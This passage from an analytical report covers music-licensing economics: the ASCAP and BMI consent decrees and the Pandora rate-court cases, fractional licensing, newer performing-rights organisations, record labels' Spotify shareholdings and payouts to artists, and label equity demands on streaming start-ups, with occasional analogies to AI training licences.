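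ASCAP had asked Cote for 1.85% in 2011 and 2012, 2.5% in 2013, and 3% in 2014 and 2015. Pandora wanted to pay 1.7%, the rate for commercial radio stations, and agreed to buy a station in Rapid City, South Dakota, to try to qualify for it. Cote found the question close but refused Pandora that rate, and set 1.85% for all five years.

Cote rejected the 2013 deals as benchmarks because Sony and Universal had used their market power to charge more than a competitive price. Cote also found "troubling coordination" between the two publishers and ASCAP. In late 2012 ASCAP's staff negotiated a licence with Pandora that would have included Sony's songs. Universal's publishing chief urged ASCAP's chief executive to "be strong" and push for more money, and Sony threatened to sue ASCAP if it signed. ASCAP rejected the deal on December 14, just over two weeks before Sony's withdrawal took effect.

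Pandora repeatedly asked Sony for a list of its songs so it could take them down if talks failed. Removing them would have taken about a week. Sony never supplied a list, and ASCAP would not release its own copy without Sony's permission. Pandora had to shut down, risk damages of up to $150,000 per song, or accept Sony's terms. It signed at 5%. Sony then leaked the main terms to the press despite a confidentiality agreement. Universal, which knew the terms, opened its own negotiations at 8% and got 7.5%.

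ASCAP also stood to gain from these deals. Its chairman, the songwriter Paul Williams, had written that the publishers would "set a higher market price", which would help ASCAP in rate court. Cote considered the deals poor benchmarks even apart from this conduct, and did not decide whether any of it was illegal.

Stanton, of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, took the opposite view of the direct licences in *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. Pandora Media, Inc.* (2015). Pandora argued for about 1.75%, its old BMI rate, but Stanton approved the 2.5% that BMI requested. There was more evidence by then. Sony and Universal had both given Pandora lists of their songs and then signed new contracts with it for 2014 at higher rates. In internal emails from December 2013, Pandora's executives discussed how much each catalogue mattered to the service but never mentioned the risk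 of accidental copyright infringement. Stanton concluded that the missing list had mostly been a lawyers' argument, and that Pandora had paid because it wanted the songs.

The new contracts are a good answer to the complaint about the lists, but they don't show that the market was competitive. Pandora's chief executive had told the Federal Trade Commission that the service could survive without Sony's catalogue but not without both Sony's and EMI's. Sony took over the licensing of EMI's songs in 2012, and in early 2014 the combined catalogue accounted for 32% of the plays of the 100 most popular songs on American radio. The price Pandora paid to avoid losing so much music may reflect Sony's size more than the value of a typical song.

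The same emails suggest that large publishers would gain most without the decrees. Pandora's managers were willing to pay Universal an industry-wide rate of 8.5%, but when BMG asked for 10%, they offered BMI's existing 1.75%. A Pandora lawyer wrote that BMG wasn't "worth" more, although the finance chief would have accepted 6%. A blanket licence covers a songwriter with a small publisher in the same deal as Universal's stars.

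Direct licences can also bring a pool's price down. DMX, which supplies background music to businesses, signed more than 850 publishers at an effective rate of $12.50 when BMI was asking for $36, and Stanton then set BMI's rate at $19. DMX had won Sony over with a large advance. A big publisher can thus accept a low royalty in return for an upfront payment to itself, and so reduce what everyone else in the pool receives. An AI developer could try this by paying a few large rightsholders well for early licences with low royalty rates.

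The sums in dispute were small for the average songwriter. On revenue of $600 million, the difference between the 3% ASCAP wanted and the 1.85% it got is $6.9 million a year. Split equally among ASCAP's nearly 500,000 members, that would be about $14 each. BMI's victory, worth $4.5 million on the same revenue, would be $7.50 for each of its 600,000 songwriters, composers and publishers. Hit songs earn far more than the average, so most members would have received even less.

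Pandora's growth affected its payments to ASCAP more than the rate did. At a constant 1.85% of revenue, the payments would have risen from about $350,000 for 2009 to $11.1 million for 2014. Pandora had still not shown that it could make a lasting profit, so a share of its profits would have paid songwriters little or nothing. Cote saw the revenue growth as a reason not to raise the percentage, since songwriters already gained from Pandora's success and had not paid for the technology behind it.

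### Songs with several owners

Many songs have more than one writer, and the writers may belong to different PROs. Under American copyright law, each co-owner can normally license the whole song as long as the others receive their share of the money, though co-writers can agree to different rules by contract. Under "full-work" licensing, a bar with only an ASCAP licence can play a song that an ASCAP member wrote with a member of another society. Under "fractional" licensing, the ASCAP licence covers only ASCAP's part of the song, so the bar needs a second licence to play it.

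For decades it made little difference whether licences were fractional, because most users had licences from all the PROs and paid each according to its market share. The question became important in 2014, when the Justice Department began reviewing the decrees at the request of ASCAP and BMI, which wanted it to allow partial withdrawals. These would give publishers far more power under fractional licensing, because a publisher that owned 10% of a song could keep the whole song off Pandora.

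The department closed its review in August 2016 without changing the decrees and announced that they already required full-work licensing. It relied first on the decrees' wording, which refers to licences to perform "works" or "compositions", not shares in them. It also argued that fractional licences don't give users the immediate access that justifies a blanket licence. A bar playing the radio can't choose a different song, as a film producer can, and no reliable database listed who owned each song. The department also feared that some owners would hold back a small share of a song to demand a high price for it.

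Songwriters objected that they might earn less, or have to rely on a society they had never joined. The department gave the industry a year to adapt and suggested that co-writers change their contracts if necessary. ASCAP and BMI would have had to drop any song they couldn't license in full. But the Second Circuit later ruled that BMI's decree, which has similar wording to ASCAP's, permits fractional licensing.

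A second review ended in January 2021, after more than 800 public comments and a two-day workshop. Delrahim again left the decrees unchanged, though with much less enthusiasm for them. Delrahim wrote that permanent decrees were "not the answer" to setting prices in a competitive market, and that compulsory licensing had too often left creators worse off. But many music users depended on the decrees, and many in the industry believed the original danger remained. Delrahim recommended a new review every five years. In *An Open Letter*, Matthews and O'Neill (2021), the heads of ASCAP and BMI, were disappointed that the department had taken no action.

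### Societies outside the decrees

The decrees bind only ASCAP and BMI. Their smaller competitors, SESAC, Global Music Rights (GMR), AllTrack and Pro Music Rights, must obey antitrust law, but no decree requires them to license everyone or to accept a price set by a judge. A songwriter who moves from ASCAP to GMR therefore regains, through GMR, the power to refuse a license. With fractional licensing, this power extends to every song the writer has a share in, including those written with ASCAP members.

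Members of the House Judiciary Committee asked the U.S. Copyright Office (2025) to look into the growing number of PROs. The Office's reply of November 2025 summarizes more than 5,000 comments. Over 4,600 of these were nearly identical submissions from ASCAP songwriters, so the total is a poor measure of the balance of opinion. The reply reports the commenters' views and makes no recommendations. Antitrust law was generally outside its scope, and it does not find that any PRO has broken that law.

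Television stations gave the clearest example of higher costs. A committee that negotiates for them said a fourth PRO had entered the market with members from the existing three. The stations now needed four licences, but "were left with the same overall license coverage" that three had given them. Radio broadcasters made the same complaint. In principle, the older PROs should have charged less as they lost songs, but the hotel industry's association said those PROs hadn't recognized that their licences were now worth less.

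ASCAP replied that total fees had risen largely because users now paid the true market value of some rights, and that the PROs' catalogues had also grown. BMI attributed the extra expense to users' own business choices. For example, a shop can subscribe to a background music service that has already cleared the rights, or play only songs from one or two PROs. Publishers and songwriters welcomed the competition among PROs for their membership.

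These claims come from interested parties, and the summary gives no figures for how much fees rose. But the stations' account is plausible, because a station that needs every catalogue can't switch to a cheaper one. The Copyright Office had warned in 2015 that regulating some PROs and not others could create an "unwarranted competitive imbalance".

An association of independent venues raised a different complaint, citing an unpublished study in which performers had written 94% of the songs they played on small stages. The association said that many of these performers don't belong to any PRO. If so, part of what small venues pay goes to other songwriters, while the performers who don't belong to a PRO receive nothing.

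### Whether the decrees hold royalties down

Publishers and PROs say the decrees depress royalties because a seller can't bargain without being able to refuse a sale. The Pandora contracts support them to some extent, since Sony and Universal got higher rates outside ASCAP and BMI than the two societies had been getting. But EMI left ASCAP and accepted ASCAP's rate of 1.85%. EMI cared less about the rate than about being paid directly, with smaller deductions.

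Users regard the decrees as the only real check on a monopoly. The restaurant industry's association told the Copyright Office that new PROs with much smaller catalogues ask for fees close to those of the established ones. This would be useful evidence if somebody measured it. Publishers and users both expect higher prices outside the decrees, publishers because they think regulation holds prices too low and users because they think unregulated sellers can abuse their power. Higher prices alone therefore can't show which side is right. A small catalogue that costs far more than its share of the music played would be better evidence of abuse, unless its songs are unusually popular.

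Manne, Morris and Stout (2019), in *Comments of the International Center for Law and Economics*, urged the Justice Department to end the decrees. They argue that regulation this old prevents new kinds of contracts in a fast-changing market. They also argue that the PROs' bargaining power comes mostly from the copyrights themselves rather than from combining them, especially when the buyer is a broadcaster that needs a lot of music. The claim about bargaining power is hard to reconcile with Pandora's behaviour, because Pandora could do without BMG's songs, or even Sony's alone, but not without Sony's and EMI's together.

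*Antitrust Regulation of Copyright Markets*, by the law professors Noti-Victor and Tang, argues that a single copyright gives its owner little market power but a very large collection can give a great deal. The professors want to extend the decree model to other concentrated markets, such as book publishing and recorded music. Their main example is the proposed merger of the publishers Penguin Random House and Simon & Schuster, which a federal court blocked in October 2022. Simon & Schuster's owner then sold it to a private equity firm, and the professors doubt that authors will benefit. They suggest that the government consider allowing some mergers on condition that the merged company license its works to anyone who asks, sometimes non-exclusively, with a rate court to settle disputes.

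Noti-Victor and Tang see the rate court as a light form of regulation because judges step in only when talks fail. They also believe judges can balance rewards for creators against public access better than ordinary antitrust law does. But the Pandora cases show the process can be slow and expensive. ASCAP's rate for 2011 to 2015 was uncertain until March 2014 and under appeal until May 2015, and BMI's trial took five weeks. Pandora's managers agreed to Universal's terms for 2014 partly because the extra royalties, about $3.4 million, would cost less than the lawsuit they expected if they refused.

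A similar decree for AI would give a start-up the same access to a large catalogue as Google, at a similar price if the two used it in similar ways. It would also prevent a pool of creators from withholding their work, even from a company whose product replaces them. Their income would depend on a judge's estimate of a fair price, and the only benchmarks might be licences that the largest rightsholders had negotiated for themselves.

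## The record labels' shares in Spotify: who owned them and who was paid

In 2008 the biggest record companies became part-owners of Spotify, a Swedish start-up that needed their recordings for its streaming service. So did Merlin, an agency that licenses music to digital services for independent labels. According to Reid (2018), they all got their shares as part of their licensing deals. No rate court supervised these deals, because the ASCAP and BMI decrees cover songs, not recordings. The labels could therefore take payment in any form Spotify would agree to.

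### What the labels paid for their shares

Music Business Worldwide's *Here’s exactly how many shares the major labels and Merlin bought* traces the deal to a December 2008 company filing in Luxembourg, where Spotify is registered. The music companies paid €8,804.40, or 2.5 euro cents a share, for 352,176 of Spotify's 1,956,531 shares (18%).

The news leaked the following summer, with slightly different figures. The 1709 Blog's *Are recording artists being excluded* (2009) repeated a press report that the labels held 17.3% and had paid a fraction of the price two venture capital funds paid. As the title suggests, people were asking about the artists' share within a year of the deal.

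The table combines Universal's stake with that of EMI, a label Universal later bought. Music Business Worldwide estimated Merlin's sale price and the 2018 percentages for Universal, Warner and Merlin.

| Owner | Stake in 2008 | Price paid | Stake in spring 2018 | Sales by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, with EMI | 7% | €3,424 | about 3.5% | part, for $467 million |
| Sony | 6% | €2,935 | 5.7% | half, for $768 million |
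| Warner | 4% | €1,957 | about 1.9% | all, for $504 million |
| Merlin | 1% | €489 | about 0.5% | all, for $128–151 million |

The estimates start from Warner's announcement in May 2018 that it had sold about 75% of its Spotify shares for roughly $400 million. The shares had closed at between $143.99 and $170 in the preceding weeks, so before the sale Warner must have owned between 3.1 and 3.7 million of Spotify's 178 million shares, or about 1.9%, down from 4%. Music Business Worldwide assumed that dilution had also halved the stakes of Universal and Merlin. For Universal this looks about right, because the stake was 3.3% at the end of 2022 and 3.10% at the end of 2025, according to its annual reports. Sony's stake barely shrank because, according to the site's unnamed sources, Sony had bought more shares.

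Dilution shrank the labels' original 18% stake without making them poorer, because the new investors' money helped Spotify grow into a company worth $28.5 billion by May 2018. Their remaining stake was then worth about $2.6 billion. But the shares gave the labels little control. Spotify's two founders later held 77.4% of the votes with only 30.6% of the ordinary shares.

A few thousand euros was not all the labels gave for these stakes. Unlike the venture funds, which had only money to offer, they could also offer recordings. If the shares were part of the payment for those recordings, the musicians who made the recordings had at least a moral claim to some of the proceeds.

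### Who sold, and when

Spotify's shares began trading in New York on April 3, 2018, and three of the four owners started selling almost at once. MusicRow's *Warner Music Group Sells 75 Percent of Spotify Shares for $400 Million* (2018) reports that Sony first sold 17.2% of its holding for more than $260 million. Sony eventually sold half of its shares, and Warner had sold all of its shares by August. Warner's chief executive, Steve Cooper, was optimistic about Spotify but said that Warner's business was music, not holding listed shares for years. Warner and its artists got a single payment after a ten-year wait, and no share of Spotify's later growth.

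Universal waited eight years, and its board authorised the sale of half its stake in March 2026, according to the company statement in TheWrap's *Universal Music Group to Sell Half of Its Spotify Stake* (2026). The public learned of the plan on April 29, three weeks after the investment firm Pershing Square had launched a $64 billion takeover bid that involved selling all of Universal's Spotify shares. Universal rejected the bid a month later. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal is selling 50% of its Spotify stake, generating around $1.4 billion* (2026) calculated that half the stake was worth about $1.4 billion when Universal announced the sale. Spotify's share price had fallen by more than a tenth the day before the announcement.

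Universal planned to sell half of its Spotify stake, and by the end of June it had sold just under a third of that half for €403 million ($467 million) before costs. Its debt figures for that date, in Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music Group generated 3.83bn in Q2* (2026), include only €379 million from the sale, so the rest may have arrived later or been spent on costs. In early August, Universal still owned about 2.6% of Spotify, worth about $2.6 billion, of which it still planned to sell about $1 billion.

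Universal is using its own part of the proceeds to buy back its shares, which tends to raise the value of those that remain. *UMG has now bought back nearly €1 billion of its shares* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) reports that Universal finished these purchases in early September at a cost of €999.2 million. The latest published figure for the Spotify sale was still from June. Universal's shareholders therefore had the full benefit of the buyback before the company completed the sale that was meant to pay for most of it. In August, Universal had not yet said when its artists would get their money.

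Waiting was still profitable. In August 2026 a Spotify share was worth roughly $470, about three times its price in the spring of 2018. Warner's stake would have been worth around $1.5 billion if Warner had kept it. But nobody could be sure of that in 2018, and the labels decided for the artists whether to wait, though a musician with rent to pay might have preferred a third of the money eight years earlier.

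### How much went to the artists

Warner credited 25% of its $504 million, or $126 million, to its artists' accounts, but much of that may never have reached them as cash because Warner first applied it to their unrecouped balances. A label usually pays an artist an advance and covers recording costs, then keeps the artist's royalties until they have repaid those sums. The unrecouped balance is the amount still outstanding, which artists don't normally have to repay out of their own pockets. Sony ignored these balances and paid its artists in full, and Universal has promised to do the same. The industry calls such payments non-recoupable.

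Suppose an artist's portion of the Spotify money is $10,000, and the artist has an unrecouped balance of $50,000.

| Rule | Cash the artist receives now | Unrecouped balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Credited against the balance (Warner) | $0 | $40,000 |
| Non-recoupable (Sony, Universal) | $10,000 | $50,000 |

The credit has some value. If the artist's recordings earn $4,000 a year in royalties, the balance will reach zero and the artist will start to receive cash after 10 years instead of 12 and a half. But if the recordings stop selling before then, the artist will never receive any of the $10,000. An artist with a balance of only $6,000 would have received $4,000 from Warner straight away, and one with no balance would have received the full amount under either rule.

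This rule can matter more than the artists' percentage. If half of Warner's $126 million went to artists with large balances, artists received only $63 million in cash, or 12.5% of the proceeds. Raising their share from 25% to 28% would have added $15 million.

In 2018, Universal agreed to share the proceeds of any sale of its Spotify shares with its artists. When Taylor Swift signed with the company that November, she made it a condition of her contract that the money be non-recoupable for all of them, meaning that Universal would not keep it to offset their unrecouped balances. She wrote that Universal expected to offer "much better terms than paid out previously by other major labels". Sony had already disregarded its artists' unrecouped balances, so the clear improvement was over Warner.

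An unknown singer could not have won this concession. Universal badly wanted to sign Swift, and she used that bargaining power for thousands of people who had none. Stars more often use such power to improve their own contracts. As Swift described it, the condition did not set a percentage.

Universal has not published a percentage for artists either. Its finance chief said only that the payments would follow its royalty policies. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal has sold a chunk of Spotify stock for around $467M* (2026) derived the usual estimate of about 28% from Pershing Square's bid. Pershing Square expected Universal's whole stake to fetch $3.1 billion, with $1.7 billion left after taxes and the artists' share. If artists got 28%, or about $870 million, taxes would take the other $530 million. A lower tax bill would imply a larger share for artists, so the estimate depends on an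 outside bidder's guess about Universal's taxes.

At 28%, artists would receive $131 million from the shares sold by June 2026, and about $410 million in all if the remaining $1 billion sells as planned. If Universal divides the money in proportion to royalties, a star who earns 1% of royalties would receive $1.31 million of the $131 million, and a musician who earns 0.001% would receive $1,310.

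These sums are modest compared with what the labels earn from music. Warner's recorded-music business took in $791 million in the first quarter of 2018, more than one and a half times what its entire Spotify stake brought in. Universal's subscription and streaming revenue from all services was €1.64 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would take about six months to match the €3.2 billion its Spotify shares were worth at the end of 2025. For most artists, a slightly better royalty rate over many years would be worth more than a share of the stock.

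### Merlin and the independent labels

Merlin sold its whole stake within about six weeks of Spotify's listing. In a statement quoted by Complete Music Update, it said that holding shares in a listed company long term was outside its remit, and that it had passed the proceeds to its eligible members. Merlin is a non-profit and keeps only what it needs to operate. Its chief executive, Charles Caldas, told Reid that Merlin had held the shares for its members and had paid them by late May.

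Merlin did not say how much it made. If it made the estimated $128–151 million, its 800 members would have received an average of $160,000 to $190,000 each. But those members represented tens of thousands of labels. If there were 20,000, the average label would have received between $6,400 and $7,600, before paying its artists anything.

Merlin paid its members quickly and kept little for itself, but those members were companies. Music Week's *Merlin sells Spotify stake, passes proceeds to members* pointed out that they still had to share the money with their artists, which was likely to take a long time. A non-profit pool can guarantee what it pays its members but has much less control over what they do with the money.

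Some independent labels distribute their music through the major labels, and at first it was unclear whether they would get anything. The majors had promised a share to the artists they had signed directly. The Worldwide Independent Network, a federation of independent labels' associations, asked the majors to include the labels they distributed, according to Complete Music Update. Sony and Warner agreed. Sony's pledge covered "any net gain" from its stake, which would include profits on the extra shares it had apparently bought with its own money.

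### How a label can gain while its artists lose

A label that owns part of a streaming service earns money from it in two ways, royalties and share gains, and may pass on different fractions of each. Let T be the royalties that the service pays the label, and let V be what the service would be worth if it didn't have to pay them. After paying, it is worth V − T. The label owns a fraction α of the service, for which it paid almost nothing. It gives its artists a fraction a of the royalties and a fraction b of the share gains. It therefore keeps

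(1 − a)T + (1 − b)α(V − T)

and its artists receive aT + bα(V − T).

Suppose V is $1 billion, T is $100 million and the label owns 5% of the service. The label's shares are worth 5% of $900 million, or $45 million. If it passes on half of the royalties and 28% of the share gains to its artists, it keeps $50 million in royalties and $32.4 million in share gains, a total of $82.4 million. The artists receive $50 million plus $12.6 million, or $62.6 million.

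Owning shares in the service doesn't by itself give the label a reason to want lower royalties. If it simply accepted $10 million less, it would lose $5 million from the half it keeps. The service would be worth $10 million more, but the label's 5% stake would gain only $500,000.

The conflict of interest arises when the service offers extra shares to make up for lower royalties. Suppose it pays $90 million in royalties and gives the label enough new shares to bring its holding to $55 million. The label and its artists still receive $145 million between them. But the label keeps $84.6 million, $2.2 million more than before, and the artists receive $60.4 million, $2.2 million less.

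For each dollar moved from royalties to shares, the label gives up 1 − a, or 50 cents, and receives 1 − b, or 72 cents. It gains the difference, a − b, or 22 cents, and the artists lose the same amount. The label therefore profits from the swap whenever b is less than a, and gains nothing if it pays artists the same percentage of both kinds of income.

A label that keeps all of its share gains (b = 0) might even accept a bad price, because it would come out ahead with anything more than 50 cents' worth of shares for each dollar of royalties it gave up. Its artists would lose 50 cents and get nothing in return. They would also bear a risk they hadn't chosen, since a start-up's shares may become worthless.

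Artists with large unrecouped balances are an exception. Extra royalties only reduce their balance, but a non-recoupable payment from a share sale reaches them as cash. Such a band might reasonably prefer 28 cents in cash to a 50-cent credit against a balance it will never clear.

A label is most tempted to accept lower royalties when it first negotiates for shares, because afterwards a small stake gives it little reason to do so. Universal promised to share its gains only in 2018, a decade after it got the stock. If it had expected in 2008 to keep all the gains, the later promise could compensate artists but could not change the terms it had already accepted. To protect artists from this conflict, a label would have to commit to how it will split the gains before it negotiates.

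### The Black Sheep lawsuit

In January 2023 Andres Titus and William McLean, who recorded as the rap duo Black Sheep in the 1990s, accused Universal of accepting "substantially lower royalty payments" from Spotify in return for shares and hiding the arrangement from its artists, according to WSTW's *Universal Music Beats $750M Lawsuit Over Spotify Equity*. Universal would have had to share any higher royalties with them, but it kept the shares.

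Their 1990 contract with PolyGram, a label that later became part of Universal, entitled them to 50% of "net receipts" from the use of their recordings. They argued that Universal should have given its artists half of its Spotify shares or the equivalent in cash. They hoped to represent other Universal artists in a class action, and estimated the underpayment at about $750 million. Universal called the claim "patently false and absurd" and said it had a long record of fighting for artists' pay.

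Judge Jennifer Rochon dismissed the case that November because the duo had sued too late, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal prevails in lawsuit alleging it owed artists $750m in Spotify royalties* (2023). New York law normally allows six years for a contract claim, but their contract allowed only two. Any breach would have happened in 2008, and even a second breach when Spotify went public in 2018 would have been too old to sue over.

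Rochon also found that Universal had not broken the contract, which defined net receipts as money "solely attributable" to the duo's recordings. Nobody could trace Universal's Spotify shares to one act's music. The contract also gave Universal sole discretion over how to distribute and exploit the recordings, so the company was free to accept a lower royalty. According to Complete Music Update's *New York judge dismisses Black Sheep lawsuit on Universal’s Spotify equity*, Universal could structure its deals as it saw fit, provided it paid royalties on income directly attributable to the duo's music. Rochon did not let the duo amend the complaint because she thought no amendment could fix it.

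The allegation of secrecy was only partly convincing, since newspapers and blogs had reported the labels' shareholdings in 2009. But those reports didn't say whether the labels had given up royalties to get the shares. The court didn't have to decide whether they had, because Universal would have won either way. The ruling therefore shows only that this contract would have allowed such a trade, not that Universal refused one.

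The two-year limit was especially hard on the artists. They would have had to sue over the 2008 deal by 2010, eight years before Spotify's shares had a public market price. A claim based on the 2018 listing would have expired in 2020, six years before Universal sold any of its stock.

If the contract had covered shares, and every Universal artist had been entitled to half, the artists would have received about $233 million of the $467 million from the first sales, instead of an estimated $131 million. Contract wording has previously decided how much artists earn from new technology. FBT Productions, a company that held rights in Eminem's music, sued Universal over whether an iTunes download was a licensed use, which would have earned Eminem 50%, or an ordinary sale, which paid much less. The companies settled out of court.

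The definition in Black Sheep's contract would cause the same problem if a label took shares in an AI developer. It is even harder to attribute a share to one musician's work when a model is trained on millions of recordings. An artist whose contract doesn't mention shares would have to rely on the label's promises.

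## Equity demands on digital music start-ups and their effect on competition

Several digital music companies, including Spotify, gave record labels shares as well as royalties. A start-up that disliked a label's terms could not get the same recordings elsewhere, so those terms influenced which services launched.

In the United States, a service that lets listeners pick each song on demand needs the label's permission for every recording. No compulsory licence covers this use, so the government doesn't set a price and a label can refuse. Casey Rae, a music policy specialist, says in the Library of Congress' *Interview Casey Rae* that this gives the labels "tremendous amounts of leverage" over the services.

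### Why a streaming service needs every major label

Most listeners expect a streaming service to have nearly all popular music. In Britain, the three major labels held the recording rights to 92% of the 1,000 most popular singles of 2021, according to the *Music and streaming final report* (2022) by the country's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority. A service can't replace one label's music with another's, because a subscriber who wants to hear Taylor Swift may not be satisfied with Beyoncé.

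Suppose a start-up would take in $10 million a year with all three labels' catalogues but only $1 million if any one were missing. Each label can argue that its music adds $9 million. The three claims total $27 million, so the start-up can't pay them all in full, but each label can still ask for much more than its share of the listening would suggest.

A failed negotiation also hurts the service more than the label. British subscribers usually pay by the month and can leave at once, often for a rival that has the missing songs. The label goes on collecting royalties from that rival, and its artists can't easily leave because they have signed long contracts. The Competition and Markets Authority found that services get better terms as they grow and labels come to depend on their payments, but a start-up has to negotiate before it has any subscribers.

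A start-up also has little cash, and shares are one of the few other things it can offer. *Saving the Spotify Revolution* (Teague, 2012), a law journal note, describes the major labels as gatekeepers that demanded part-ownership in exchange for their recordings. Sony told the British regulator that its small investments help new services that could not otherwise offer the necessary financial guarantees. Both accounts may be right, since a start-up can be glad to pay in shares and still pay too much. If investors value the company at $50 million, an 18% stake for the labels is worth $9 million, and the founders could have sold those shares to raise money.

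### From MusicNet to MySpace Music

The labels first tried to run their own services. Sony and Universal owned pressplay, while the parent companies of Warner, BMG and EMI owned MusicNet with the software company RealNetworks. Each service opened in December 2001 with about 100,000 tracks, according to *Licensing in the Shadow of Copyright* (DiCola and Touve, 2014). Those tracks were only part of what the five major labels of the time owned, and neither service attracted many subscribers.

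The US Justice Department investigated whether the labels were using these joint ventures to coordinate their licensing or hold back independent services. It closed the inquiry in December 2003, saying it had found no evidence of harm to competition or consumers. By then Apple's iTunes store was selling music from all five companies. The labels' own services had not succeeded even though the labels controlled so many recordings, partly because each service at first lacked some of the music its rival had.

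Labels then took minority stakes in other companies' services. Universal, Warner and Sony BMG acquired small stakes in YouTube as part of licensing deals shortly before Google agreed to buy it for $1.65 billion in October 2006. The New York Times reported that the labels could together receive as much as $50 million, or about 3% of the price. YouTube's users had already uploaded many of the labels' songs and videos, so the deals also reduced the company's risk of lawsuits. An AI developer that trains on recordings before seeking licences is in a similar position.

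MySpace Music, a joint venture that the social network MySpace started with the major labels in 2008, turned out worse. The labels received minority stakes, but MySpace was already losing users to Facebook. News Corporation, which had bought the network for $580 million in 2005, sold it for about $35 million in 2011. The labels' shares in MySpace Music were probably worth little by then.

### The leaked Sony contract

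Contracts between labels and streaming services are almost always confidential, but in May 2015 the technology news site The Verge published the terms of Sony's 2011 licence for Spotify's American service. The Verge reported advances of $9 million for the first year, $16 million for the second, and $17.5 million for an optional third. Because the third year was optional, accounts of the contract's length differ. Engadget's *Spotify's deal with Sony reveals the high costs of streaming music* (2015) puts the advances at $42.5 million and calls it a two-year deal, while The Trichordist's *Verge leak shows how Sony let Spotify get off cheap* (2015) calls it a three-year deal.

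Spotify's advances to Sony were prepaid royalties, like the advance a label pays an artist. If Sony's music earned $12 million in royalties in the first year, Spotify would owe only the $3 million above its $9 million advance. If it earned $7 million, Sony would normally keep the $2 million difference. Complete Music Update points out that some services sign licences and never open, which gives labels a reason to ask for money upfront. But a start-up has to raise that money before it knows whether anyone will subscribe.

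The contract also set a minimum payment of $0.00225 for each stream on Spotify's free tier, which rose to $0.0025 if the service missed its growth targets. At the lower rate, the $9 million advance would have paid for 4 billion free streams. Rightsholders say such terms encourage a service to grow, but they also raise the minimum payment by 11% when the service is growing more slowly than planned.

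Engadget reported that advances usually go straight to the record company and that musicians had probably received little of the money. The Trichordist, a musicians' advocacy blog, considered $42.5 million fairly low for a catalogue of Sony's size, and replied that a label still owes its artists royalties on every stream, whether or not it was paid in advance. That reply is convincing as long as streams use up the advance. In the example above, though, no recording earned the extra $2 million, so an artist whose contract covers only money from particular recordings might get none of it. Black Sheep's claim to Universal's Spotify shares faced the same problem.

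Sony also had a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitled it to advances on terms at least as good as any other label's. Some other contracts between major labels and services apply such clauses to royalty rates. Suppose a start-up with annual revenue of $10 million pays 55% of it to labels, divided by their shares of listening. The smallest major label, with 15% of listening, refuses to sign unless the rate for its music rises to 60%. That concession alone would cost $75,000 a year. If the two other majors account for another 60% of listening and have most-favoured-nation clauses, their rates also rise to 60%, and the total cost is $375,000 a year.

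The clauses therefore give a service more reason to resist any increase, which may keep the rate down. But if the service can't launch without the third label, and that label demands a higher rate, it will have to pay all three more. The Competition and Markets Authority notes that this uncertainty about costs could deter new services. It saw no sign that Universal used these clauses for royalty rates in Britain, and it thought their effect was limited because the major labels had little reason to undercut one another anyway.

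Other clauses limited what a service could do after it launched. Many contracts with major labels required the service to carry the label's whole catalogue, so it couldn't threaten to drop the less popular songs. Some barred it from promoting cheaper music over the label's. A few let the label reopen the deal if the service began signing artists itself and came to own more than a set share of the music it streamed.

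### What founders and executives told researchers

Two American studies used interviews to find out how copyright affected new music services. For *Copyright and innovation*, the law professor Carrier (2012) interviewed 31 chief executives, founders and vice-presidents from technology companies, record labels and venture capital firms. Carrier asked about the years around the court order against Napster, a service that let people copy songs from one another's computers.

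Carrier concluded that the Napster decision reduced innovation, discouraged licensing talks and left a venture capital "wasteland". Founders and investors feared large damages and, in some cases, personal liability. Carrier's interviewees attributed the labels' slow response partly to pressure from record shops and bonuses that rewarded short-term results.

Marks, who worked for the Recording Industry Association of America, the labels' trade body, objected in *Debunking the “Stifling Innovation” Myth* that the years after Napster saw vigorous licensing and large investments in music services. Carrier (2013), in *Copyright and Innovation*, replied that Marks put too much weight on old business models and was oddly upbeat about technologies the labels had tried to stop. The two claims are partly compatible, because licensing could grow while services that might have competed with the labels'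 preferred partners disappeared.

Internet shares began to collapse in March 2000, four months before a judge first ordered Napster to stop the copying, and venture capital soon became scarce across the technology industry. This timing makes it doubtful that the Napster ruling was the ideal natural experiment Carrier called it. Without a comparison group, such as start-ups that didn't depend on copyright, interviews can't separate the effects of the ruling from those of the crash. People whose companies failed may also prefer to blame the labels. The interviews are better evidence of how lawsuits frightened particular founders than of how many services the country lost.

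DiCola and Touve studied the licensing process by gathering data on more than 20 music services over more than a decade and interviewing over 30 people who had taken part in negotiations, including rightsholders. Services that succeeded in getting licences took a median of about 18 months, with the quickest taking nine months and the slowest more than 24. About five-sixths of the time was spent on talks with the major labels and publishers.

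If a start-up spends $500,000 a month on staff and offices, 18 months of talks cost it $9 million, including $7.5 million for the time spent negotiating with the majors. It has no subscribers during that time, and a label can weaken the start-up's position by stalling.

Collective licensing seems to have made part of the process easier. Rdio, a streaming service, opened in 2010 with more than 7 million tracks, about 70 times as many as MusicNet or pressplay. DiCola and Touve attribute such growth mainly to the rise of large aggregators, which license many independent labels' recordings together. Licensing songs had once taken years, but could now take less than 90 days for certain standard uses. But the time needed to license the most important recordings fell by only about three months over the decade.

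The median covers only services that obtained licences, so it leaves out those that ran out of money first. DiCola and Touve acknowledge that secrecy makes it impractical to build a large data set of successes and failures. They also found that rate-setting proceedings take about as long as direct talks. A compulsory licence would remove the labels' power to refuse, but a service might still wait a long time to learn what it would have to pay.

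### How a stake in one service affects its rivals

A label that owns part of one streaming service may gain from charging a rival more. Suppose a label receives $3 a month for each subscriber to either of two services, A and B. If the label raises B's fee by 15 cents, B raises its price and loses 100,000 of its 1 million subscribers. Half of those move to A and half give up streaming.

The label gains $135,000 a month from B's remaining 900,000 subscribers. It loses $300,000 from those who leave B but recovers $150,000 from those who join A. Its income falls by $15,000, so the increase isn't worthwhile.

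Suppose the label also owns shares in A, which earns $2 a month on each extra subscriber after paying for music. A's profit rises by $100,000.

| Label's stake in A | Change in royalties | Share of A's extra profit | Total change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$15,000 | $0 | −$15,000 |
| 5% | −$15,000 | $5,000 | −$10,000 |
| 15% | −$15,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
| 30% | −$15,000 | $30,000 | +$15,000 |

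If the label owns more than 15% of A, it profits from harming B. With a smaller stake, it has less reason to do so, though the label may still raise the fee slightly. The incentive also depends on how many of B's lost subscribers join A. If nearly all of them did, the label would profit from the higher fee even without a stake in A.

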